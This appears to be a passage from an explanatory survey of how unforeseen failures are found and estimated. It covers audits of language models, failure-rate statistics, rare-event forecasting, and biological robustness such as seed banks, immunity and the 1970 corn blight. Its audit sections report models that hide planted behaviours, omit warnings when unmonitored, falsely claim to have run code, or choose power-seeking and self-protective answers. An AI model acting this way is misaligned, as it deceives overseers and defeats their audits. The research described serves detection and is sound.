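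Machine learning researchers also tried to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets. In 63% of cases they named a behaviour that the dataset caused, and the best AI auditor did so in 86%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. These scores overstate how well the researchers and the auditor could predict. By the paper's count, 67% of the 64 datasets made a model resist shutdown, so a person who gave that answer every time would probably have beaten the researchers. Counting only the behaviour that each dataset was built to cause gives a clearer comparison. On that measure, the researchers scored 21% and the AI auditor 57%, while guessing would have scored 12.5%.

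The results show that a model can sometimes predict a side effect when experts can't. They don't show how often ordinary training data have surprising effects, because the search selected datasets whose effects were surprising. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. A developer's task is harder in one respect, because developers don't have a list of eight behaviours that includes the right one.

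### Auditing for hidden behaviours

An audit of a finished model may find side effects that nobody could predict from the data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well audits work by planting 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations that show it or with documents that describe it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

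The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. This tool used another model to write many varied fragments of text, which the model under audit then continued without the usual chat format. With this tool, the agent succeeded in over 80% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents. For models that had learned from conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared under the stronger method of training models not to confess. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped less. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without improving the audit, because the agent seldom used the tool, could not tell evidence from noise or failed to form a guess from the evidence.

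Limited-parameter finetuning is meant to detect tendencies that conversation does not reveal. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but change only a small share of its parameters, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour despite this restriction, while one without it should struggle.

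In one test, Kane and colleagues trained a model to omit warnings about danger only when its instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish this model from a harmless one, but the restricted training could. The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted, the tendency of Qwen3.6-35B to claim it has run code when it has not. With 5% of the model's numbers free to change, this behaviour reached 64% of its level under unrestricted training. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in this model. An auditor using the method does not need to know what triggers a behaviour but, as with SURF, has to name the behaviour first. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

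### Comparing a model before and after

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for side effects without anyone having to name a behaviour first. The system gives the same prompts to a model before and after a change. For each group of related prompts, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how they differ. Another language model then uses that description to judge new answers without being shown which version wrote them. The system keeps a description only if the judgements pass a statistical test that corrects for the large number of descriptions.

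The researchers first instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, and the system identified the persona in every run, even from prompts on other subjects. They then tested models that had actually been changed. On their largest set of prompt groups, an average of 108 out of 135 descriptions passed the test for a model retrained on another model's reasoning, and 41 passed for a model whose stored knowledge had been edited.

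Rare effects are harder to detect. Suppose a retrained model gives a malicious answer 5.9% of the time, as in Betley's larger set of questions, and otherwise answers like the original. Even a perfect description of the difference would separate the two versions with an AUROC of only 0.53, because 94.1% of the comparisons would be decided by chance (0.059 + 0.941 × 0.5). The weakest differences that passed the test in these two case studies had AUROCs of around 0.6. The system might therefore just detect the effect on questions that draw malicious answers 20% of the time, where the AUROC would be 0.60. It would miss an effect that depends on a trigger its prompts don't contain.

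### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's side effects, so auditors need planted behaviours to calculate how much they miss. But AuditBench shows that the result depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour, and real side effects may not resemble planted ones. Planted blind spots were also a poor guide to real ones in the tests of image classifiers.

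In some ways planted behaviours are easier to find than unintended ones. Each AuditBench model has one behaviour that can be described in a sentence, whereas most of Ye and colleagues' datasets caused several. The auditing agent also starts from the fact that there is something to find, and it is not penalised for nine wrong guesses. A company auditing a new model does not know whether there is anything to find, and each false lead takes staff time.

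In another way, the planted behaviours are harder to find than accidental ones, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to hide them, which developers do not normally do with an accident. The side effect in Betley's model was apparent as soon as someone asked the model about its values. Success rates on planted behaviours are therefore useful for comparing tools on the same models, but they are a weak basis for estimating what share of unplanned side effects an audit would catch. Tests on natural behaviours do not establish that share either, because researchers can only use behaviours that have already been found.

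### What safety benchmarks cover

A safety benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing how models handle particular risks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and sorted them by what people know about the risk:

- 170 tested known knowns, risks that researchers have confirmed and monitor, such as familiar ways of getting a model to break its rules.
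- 33 tested known unknowns, for example by searching for new versions of familiar attacks.
- 5 tested unknown knowns, problems that are well documented elsewhere but that safety tests usually ignore, such as changes in the kind of input a model receives.
- 2 addressed unknown unknowns. One used language models to write new tests, and the other let several models interact.

The last figure is partly due to how benchmarks work. To compare models, people need to agree on the questions and on what counts as a bad answer, and by then they have foreseen the failure. Open-ended searches and audits are better suited to finding unknown unknowns, so the count does not measure the total effort spent on them. It does mean that a good benchmark score is weak evidence about them. Yu and colleagues recommend that each benchmark list the risks it covers and those it leaves out, and found that only 72 of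 the 210 were explicit about this.

### Do models know what they can do?

Developers would have fewer failures to search for if a model could predict its own. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident on average, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they could not.

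In another experiment, models were offered nine tasks in sequence and could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each. A model that accepted every task would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that always knew whether it would succeed would average 50 cents per offer. Even after seeing their earlier failures, all the models put their average chance of success above 50%. Several, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more offers and earned more. The main problem was the models' inaccurate estimates, since their choices were roughly rational given those estimates.

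Working on a task did not reliably make the models better at predicting whether they would succeed. On longer software tasks, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at recognising success at the end than at the start. More capable models in the study were not generally better at judging their own abilities, although the Claude models were improving on the single-step tasks. The newest models studied were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much more capable ones have since appeared.

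A developer can correct for consistent overconfidence. If a model has succeeded on 60% of the tasks for which it predicted a 90% chance of success, the developer can treat its next "90%" as 60%. This works only while new tasks resemble the earlier ones.

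## Estimating how many failures remain unseen

Searches and audits find particular failures, but a team also needs to know how much it has missed. Statisticians can estimate this without knowing what the missing failures are. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of every kind of thing that a sample does not contain. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), biologists use the same quantity to work out how many more genomes they must sequence to capture a given share of genetic variation.

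### Counting the kinds seen once

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in 10,000 conversations, and 12 kinds of failure appear exactly once. Each of the 12 conversations with one of these failures would show a new kind of failure to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. None of the remaining conversations would, because any failure in them also appears elsewhere in the test. The next conversation therefore has about a 0.12% chance of showing a new kind of failure, and in a million conversations about 1,200 would show kinds that the test missed.

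The formula leaves out kinds of failure that appear often. If a test of another chatbot finds 50 kinds of failure, each at least 20 times, the estimate is zero, even though this chatbot fails far more often than the first one. Its developer has many failures to fix but has probably already seen most of them.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61 ÷ n, where n is the number of observations. For 10,000 conversations, the typical error would then be about 0.8 percentage points, several times the estimate. But the worst case arises only when rare kinds make up a large share of the observations. For a chatbot that seldom fails, the error is much smaller. Another 10,000 conversations might easily show 8 or 16 kinds of failure exactly once, which would change the forecast to 800 or 1,600 in a million.

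The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds of failure those 1,200 conversations would involve. There must be several, because a single kind that common would almost certainly have appeared in the test, but there could be hundreds. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes a method by Good and Toulmin for estimating the number of new kinds. For a second test of the same size, it takes the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. If the first test showed 12 kinds once, 5 twice and 2 three times, the second should reveal about 12 − 5 + 2 = 9 new ones. The method breaks down when the second test is much larger than the first. If it is t times as large, the sum becomes 12t − 5t² + 2t³, and for a million further conversations (t = 100) it predicts almost two million new kinds, more than one per conversation.

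Both methods depend on how people sort failures into kinds. One reviewer may record "refuses a question about kitchen knives in Russian" and "refuses a question about kitchen knives in Polish" as two kinds, each seen once. Another may record both as "needless refusal", seen twice. The first reviewer adds two to the Good–Turing count, while the second adds nothing. Neither is wrong, but a developer who wants a low estimate can get one by using broad categories, so choosing the categories before the test is safer. A sensible rule might be to treat two failures as different kinds if they need different repairs.

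*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass has a relative error that shrinks to zero for every distribution as the sample grows. A tiny missing mass, for example, is hard to estimate. If the unseen failures together affect 0.001% of conversations, a test of 10,000 will usually contain none of them, and the estimate will be zero.

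### What a test without failures can prove

A clean test still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the limit with 95% confidence, we look for the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

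p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 10,000 conversations can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million conversations.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) applied this reasoning to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

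The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it applies only if nobody dies. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths. Less severe events are easier to study because they are more common. Reported injuries occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish safety against deaths before cars go on sale.

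In a mailing-list discussion of the report *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Thomas (2016) added that the test cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with. For example, driving a fleet 275 million miles on dry motorways provides little evidence of its reliability on icy streets.

### Forecasting rare answers from language models

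The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. Developers of language models can learn more from a trial by running the same query hundreds of times or calculating how likely a given answer is. This matters because a widely used model answers a very large number of queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

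Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. A prompt that asks for instructions for making a poison may draw a refusal almost every time and still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Most of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these highest values grow with the number of queries in a regular way. If p(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, then roughly

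−log p(n) = c × n⁻ᵇ

where c and b are constants that the developer estimates from the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in queries has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the pattern continues, the exponent for one query in 10,000 will be about 2.7, and for one in 100,000 about 1.8. The developer should then expect the worst of 100,000 queries to succeed about once in 60 attempts, although the worst in the test succeeded about once in 10,000.

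The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tails of very different distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape and fit a straight line to transformed values for the ten highest-scoring queries. Because the fit uses so few points, the forecast can change a lot from one test set to another.

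In their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method, which uses only the highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The simpler method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer may rely on one when deciding to release a model.

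The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is over 99%. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A second experiment dealt with ordinary use. The team generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often each made Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-protective answer to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the most important cases, where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. Answers to multiple-choice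 questions may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them at the scale of real deployments would take millions or billions of queries. They expect the trend to continue at that scale, but nobody has confirmed it. Like SURF, the method works only for a behaviour that someone has named. Good–Turing does not have this limit, because reviewers can add a new kind of failure to the list when they first see it.

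*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar forecast on 7,725 harmful queries (309 originals in 25 wordings each). Estimates from a random 30% of the queries reliably predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the 70% was only a little over twice as large as the 30% and probably contained other wordings of the same queries.

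Much of the testing effort goes into measuring very small probabilities. Importance sampling reduces this effort by testing the inputs most likely to cause failures, then giving them less weight in the estimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) objects that this deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous if they are severe. It proposes changing the agent instead. During training, the researchers repeatedly use results from a small set of tasks to forecast the worst result on a large set, and train the agent to make these forecasts accurate. The resulting agent may still be unsafe, but its developers have a better basis for deciding whether to release it.

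### Changed conditions, missed failures and adversaries

All these calculations assume that future use resembles the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that a shift in the inputs, whether accidental or caused by an attack, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common. If the developer retrains the chatbot, the 12 failures seen once describe only the old version. A team can check for such changes by using January's conversations to predict what share of February's will show new kinds of failure. If the forecast was 0.12% and the result is 0.5%, something has changed. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest repeating their measurements during deployment.

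Reviewers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half of them, at random, a test of 10,000 conversations that finds no failures supports an upper limit of 0.06% on the failure rate instead of 0.03%. If they never recognise a certain kind of failure, such as a plausible but false medical claim, more testing will not reveal it. Missing reports can also distort the human rate used for comparison. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of road injuries go unreported, which would raise the human rate from 77 to 103 injuries per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet that reported every injury would therefore look worse than it was when compared with the official human rate.

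The calculation does not hold for an adversary who adapts to the chatbot's answers. Someone who wrote queries at random, like an ordinary user, would need about 830 conversations on average to encounter one of the chatbot's unseen failures. An attacker who studies each answer and adjusts the next query may need far fewer, and can then repeat the successful query or publish it. Jones and colleagues considered only attackers who do not adapt.

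### Reserving probability for what nobody has conceived

A team building a new kind of system may have no comparable record of failures to estimate from, but it can still set aside some probability for possibilities it has not thought of. In Bayesian reasoning, a person assigns probabilities to a list of possibilities and revises them as evidence arrives. The probabilities must add up to 1, so any possibility missing from the list gets no probability. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to the list.

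Suppose engineers want to know why a delivery robot keeps stopping. They assign a probability of 60% to a sensor fault, 30% to a software error, and 10% to a catch-all for any other cause. If a technician then suggests radio interference, the engineers can take its probability out of the 10%.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposed a rule for people who had no catch-all category for possibilities they hadn't thought of. When a new possibility comes to mind, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. Suppose engineers had considered only the sensor and the software, and thought the sensor twice as likely to be the cause. If they then decided to give interference a probability of 25%, they would give the sensor 50% and the software 25%.

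Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that this is not a general rule of rationality, because a new possibility may change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working, and he concludes that the two are having an affair. Then someone points out that they may be planning his surprise party. He can now rationally think an affair less likely, relative to an ordinary friendship, than he did before. Similarly, if radio interference might explain the garbled readings that made the engineers suspect the sensor, a sensor fault should lose more probability than a software fault.

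Defenders of the rule can split this into two steps, in which the engineers first add the new possibility without changing the old ratios and then revise those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson call the split artificial because no new evidence arrives between the steps. The dispute makes little difference to the engineers, who should recheck their earlier conclusions either way.

In Karni and Vierø's first model, people never expect to discover anything new. Their *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) adds an outcome called "none of the above". If two medicines can each succeed, fail or do something unforeseen, there are nine combinations, five of which include something unforeseen. A person can give these five a probability, and can also give the unknown outcome a value, low if they fear it and high if it excites them. After a discovery, the probability reserved for the unknown may shrink, as it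 did when explorers mapped the Earth, or grow, as when the discovery of DNA's structure raised new questions.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought it was intractable to ask how large the reserve should be, because nobody can compare evidence with a hypothesis that has no content. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that people can know things about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. Someone who gets a wrapped book from a lover of experimental literature has good reason to expect something other than a novel or a poetry collection. Physicists who know how many past theories failed have reason to expect that theirs will too. These examples answer Salmon's objection in principle, but such knowledge helps more with deciding whether to raise or lower the reserve than with setting its size. Setting its size requires something like the Good–Turing count, with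 a record of how often surprises have come up in similar circumstances.

A decision also requires some idea of how good or bad the unknown outcome would be. Elmitt's (2023) book review, *Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson. Beyond Uncertainty*, uses the example of a policymaker deciding whether to cool the planet by managing sunlight. Her decision table has a column for each event she can describe and one headed "??" for the rest. *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) suggests that she fill in the last column by asking how she would judge the outcome if she knew more but was otherwise unchanged. If she thinks there is a 70% chance she would rate it −10 and a 30% chance she would rate it +5, she should enter the expected value, −5.5. This works only if she can list the judgements she might reach and trusts her better-informed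 self, and Steele and Stefánsson accept that these conditions may rarely hold.

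## Diversity and redundancy in living things

All these methods need someone who can reason about what is missing. Plants and bacteria cannot do this, yet they survive droughts, fires and diseases they have no model of. In his 2017 address, Dietterich asked whether AI researchers could learn from them.

Computer scientists often state problems as optimisations, because this defines what counts as a solution and lets them prove that a program finds it. But this works only if the objective (the measure to be maximised) is right.

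Dietterich suggests that we can view evolution as optimising robustness, although it has no written objective. The organisms alive today descend from those that survived in a complicated and uncertain environment, whether or not they had an accurate picture of it. The members of a population differ, so a threat that kills some may spare others. Many organisms can make a vital molecule through more than one chemical pathway, and humans carry two copies of most genes. Species also spread out, which protects them against local fires, landslides and outbreaks of disease.

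### Seeds that wait

Desert annuals sprout, set seed and die within a year. According to the Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks*, some of their seeds stay dormant even when conditions are good for growth. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which means accepting a lower average result in exchange for less risk.

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that sprouts yields 10 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 90% of dormant seeds survive until the next year. If a share g of the seeds sprouts, each year multiplies the number of seeds by

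10g + 0.9(1 − g) in a good year, and 0.9(1 − g) in a bad year

Growth compounds, so the long-run rate is the geometric mean of the two numbers, the square root of their product:

| Share that sprouts | Good year | Bad year | Average | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 5.45 | 0.45 | 2.95 | 1.57 |
| 90% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 4.59 | 0.90 |
| All | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

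In a simple model of an annual plant, good and bad years are equally likely. A seed that sprouts leaves 10 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. If every seed sprouts, the line multiplies by 5 a year on average, the highest average possible, but it dies out in the first bad year. If half the seeds sprout each year, the line multiplies about 89-fold over five good and five bad years. The average of 5 is correct but misleading, because it comes entirely from the rare lines that have had no bad years. After ten years, only one in 1,024 of the lines in which every seed sprouts will have survived, and each original seed in that line will have become 10 billion.

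Dormancy helps here because yields vary so much. If a sprouted seed yielded 6 seeds in a good year and 4 in a bad one, the average would still be 5, but the line would grow fastest if every seed sprouted. The theory therefore predicts that species with more variable success will sprout a smaller share of their seeds. *Bet Hedging in a Guild of Desert Annuals* (Venable, 2007) tested this with 22 years of records on 10 species. Species whose success varied more did sprout a smaller share on average, and they tended to be more sensitive to rainfall. Venable calls the test definitive, which is a little strong for a correlation across 10 species, although the theory had predicted the pattern in advance.

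The plants combine bet-hedging with predictive germination, in which seeds respond to signs that a good season is coming. Gremer, Kimball and Venable distinguished the two strategies in a study of 12 species, *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*. An engineer might similarly use a forecast for the uncertainties it covers and keep a reserve for the rest.

The strategy with the highest long-run growth does not always give the best chance of survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that began with 100 individuals. In one set of simulations, every population had a long-run growth rate of 0.95, so all were heading for extinction. Those with more variable growth were more likely to last 100 generations, presumably because a run of good years can rescue a shrinking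 population. In another example, individuals could put their offspring in a rich habitat with occasional catastrophes or in a poorer, stable one. Splitting offspring between the two gave the best chance of survival, but the best split depended on how many generations the researchers counted.

Okabe and colleagues also found that populations survive much better if individuals disperse to places with different histories. Suppose all the seeds in the example sprout, but the wind has scattered them over ten valleys with independent weather. The chance that every valley has a bad year is one in 1,024. If the valleys share the same weather, the chance is one in two, the same as for a single valley.

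### Receptors made before the disease

T cells are white blood cells that detect infections and kill infected cells. Each carries a receptor, a protein that binds to certain molecular shapes, and the body builds these receptors by combining gene segments at random. The Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025) puts the number of possible receptors at more than 10¹⁵. The body has so many different receptors that some can bind to a virus no human has met before, such as the one that caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

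Nobody can count every kind of T cell receptor in a living person, but researchers can estimate the number from a sample. Sodi, Cowley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* for T cells that had not yet met an infection. As in the Good–Turing method, the estimate depends on how many kinds appear only once. Nearly every cell in their sample had a receptor not seen in the others, and they used the few repeats to estimate lower limits of about 10 million kinds in an adult and 100 million in a child. When they simulated a body in which most receptors occurred in only one cell, the method gave an estimate about 1,000 times too low. From all the evidence, they conclude that an adult has more than 100 million kinds.

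Usually, between 0.1 and 500 in every million of these cells have a receptor that fits a given fragment of a virus. When such a cell binds to the fragment, it multiplies, and some of its descendants remain as a memory of the infection. The body doesn't have to predict the virus, as long as it has enough different receptors that some will fit and can multiply the cells that carry them.

Random receptors can also bind to the body's own tissue. The body tests new T cells in the thymus, an organ in the chest, by exposing them to fragments of its own proteins. *Multifaceted regulation of thymic tolerance by pattern recognition cascades* (2026) describes three outcomes. A cell that reacts moderately continues to develop. A cell that reacts strongly and receives a second activating signal dies, unless it also receives a survival signal. In that case it becomes a regulatory T cell, which restrains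 other immune cells.

The test cannot be complete. *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection* (2014) reports an estimate that the body can display up to about 5 million different combinations of its own fragments and the molecules that present them. If a fraction P of the presenting cells displays enough of a given fragment to kill a T cell that reacts to it, and the T cell meets n of them, its chance of escaping is

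(1 − P)ⁿ

With P = 1% and n = 300, about 5% of the T cells that react to that fragment would escape. Measurements also suggest that many escape. *The adaptation model of immunity* (2022) cites a study of T cells that recognise a protein found only in males. Men had about a third as many of these cells as women, even though the thymus should have removed them.

Regulatory T cells provide a second safeguard. In the early 1980s, Shimon Sakaguchi studied mice whose thymus had been removed three days after birth and which developed autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body. He found that injecting them with T cells from genetically identical mice could protect them. Other researchers later traced a fatal disease of mice and a rare disease of boys to faults in a gene that controls the development of regulatory T cells, so the thymus alone is evidently not enough to prevent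 such diseases.

A stricter test in the thymus would reduce such attacks but could leave "holes", meaning threats that none of the remaining receptors fit. Engineers make the same compromise between false alarms and misses when they set the threshold of a novelty detector. Sodi and colleagues found surprisingly little evidence of such holes, and suggest that the body relies more on restraining T cells than on deleting them. Restraint can also go wrong when a tumour attracts large numbers of regulatory T cells, which then protect it from the immune system.

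### The corn blight of 1970

American farmers learned in 1970 what can happen when a population loses its diversity. To produce hybrid corn, seed companies cross two varieties and must keep one of them from pollinating itself. Texas male-sterile corn made this easy because it produces no working pollen. The trait comes from the cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a plant inherits its cytoplasm from its mother. Hybrids with different genes in the nucleus could therefore all have the same cytoplasm.

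These hybrids covered more than 90% of the US corn area, according to *Genetic Diversity, Conservation, and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources* (2023), and they resisted most of the common diseases. Southern corn leaf blight was first reported in the United States in 1923, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management* (2024), a review of corn diseases in Africa. *Temporal Change, Frequency, and Spatial Distribution of Mating Types of Bipolaris maydis* (2026) attributes the epidemic to race T, a new strain of the fungus. Race T was especially harmful to plants with the Texas cytoplasm, as *Odyssey of environmental and microbial interventions in maize crop improvement* (2025) notes, whereas the most common strain infects all types of corn.

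The epidemic reduced the US harvest by 15% and cost more than $1 billion, or over $6 billion in today's money, according to *Digital decision support integrated with diagnostics and precision fungicide application* (2026). The blight is common in hot, humid regions, so cooler, drier weather elsewhere may have limited the damage. South Africa withdrew the Texas type from its breeding programmes after an outbreak in 1974.

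Diversity would not necessarily have reduced the average loss. Suppose each of ten varieties has a 10% chance of being vulnerable to the next new strain, independently of the others. A country that plants one variety has a 10% chance of exposing its whole crop. If it plants all ten in equal amounts, the average share exposed is still 10%. Partial losses become more common, because there is a 65% chance that at least one variety is vulnerable, but the chance that all ten are vulnerable is only one in 10 billion. In practice, mixed planting may also reduce the average loss, because a disease spreads less easily when many neighbouring plants are resistant.

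The calculation holds only if the varieties' weaknesses are independent. A breeder who counted different nuclear genes could have thought the 1970 crop was diverse, although most of it had the same cytoplasm. *Cytoplasm affects grain weight and filled-grain ratio in indica rice* warns that rice is similarly vulnerable. Copies of an AI system are even more alike than the hybrids were, and Dietterich mentions the danger that a flaw shared by an entire force of military robots could lead them all to attack the wrong targets.

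### Different parts that can do the same job

Biologists distinguish redundancy (several copies of the same part) from degeneracy (different parts that can do the same job). *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares a boat that has two engines with one that has sails and oars. The second engine helps if the first breaks down, but contaminated fuel can stop both, while sails and oars would still work. *Networked buffering* (2010) describes redundancy as protection against "more of the same", such as the failure of one part or higher demand for what it produces.

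Degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job, is common in living things. Cells can process glucose through two different chemical pathways, and each can substitute for the other, even though their overall effects differ. In yeast, a family of proteins that usually have separate roles can do each other's jobs when the cell makes them in different amounts. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (2023) describes simulated circuits of nerve cells that produced the same rhythm despite having completely different properties. Recordings from animals confirmed that circuits with different structures can produce the same rhythm.

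The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally pointed out how widespread such overlap is, and proposed that its absence from planned systems is an important way they differ from evolved ones. Engineers usually give each part a single function and remove unnecessary interactions to make cause and effect easier to follow. They then add copies of the parts that might fail.

*Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) explains how partial overlap in what a system's parts can do can let it use spare capacity more flexibly. Suppose a workshop has six workers and three jobs, A, B and C, each of which needs two people. In a redundant workshop, two workers know only A, two only B and two only C. If A then needs one person and C needs three, one worker is idle and C is short-staffed. In a degenerate workshop, two workers know A and B, two know B and C, and two know C and A. The spare worker from A can move to B,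 and a worker from B can move to C, so the workshop meets the new demand even though nobody planned for it. However, every worker has to learn two jobs.

Whitacre also reports simulations of simple genetic systems. Systems with redundant proteins withstood mutations well but could develop few new traits through further mutations. Systems with degenerate proteins instead withstood mutations exceptionally well and could also develop many new traits. Both kinds of system had the same total amount of each function, so extra capacity cannot explain the difference. But the model was abstract, and Whitacre acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the robustness of real organisms comes from degeneracy.

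### What robustness costs

The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano defined robustness as a system's ability to maintain a function despite internal or external disturbances. An organism can do this by changing its state completely. Tardigrades, for example, are tiny animals that nearly stop their metabolism when they dry out and can revive years later. *Origin of cancer* (2026) summarises Kitano's mechanisms for robustness as redundancy, modularity and feedback. Modularity means building a system from separate units so that damage to one does not spread, and feedback means using a system's output to correct its behaviour.

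Kitano proposed to measure robustness by adding up, over all disturbances,

probability of the disturbance × share of the function that remains

A system's robustness can be scored by taking the share of a function it keeps under each disturbance, weighting that share by the disturbance's probability, and adding up the results. If the function falls below an acceptable minimum, the share counts as zero. Suppose a cell is equally likely to face heat and starvation. If it keeps 80% of its energy production in the heat but fails when it starves, its robustness is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. This makes comparisons precise, but a disturbance that nobody has listed does not affect the score.

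Robustness has drawbacks. A complete backup doubles the resources a system needs and may reduce its performance. Protection against one disturbance can also create a weakness to another, as with the airbag. Modern airliners with electronic controls withstand turbulence and most broken parts far better than the Wright brothers' aircraft did, but they are vulnerable to a total loss of electrical power. This was not a danger for the Wrights' aircraft, which had no electrical system.

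Kitano suggested that robustness might be conserved, so that every gain against some disturbances produces an equal loss against others. This is true of some feedback systems. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* (2016) describes feedback that dampens slow fluctuations in the number of cells but amplifies some faster ones. Stronger feedback increases both effects. A similar law for whole organisms has not been proven, and Kitano presented it as an open question.

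Robustness is still worthwhile even if such a law holds, because some disturbances are more likely or more harmful than others. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* (2009) argues that engineers manage fragility, rather than eliminate it, by shifting it to more reliable parts or to outputs where errors matter less. This approach suits known weaknesses, but, as with the forest designed for expected sparks, it can leave a system exposed to a disturbance that its designers wrongly thought impossible.

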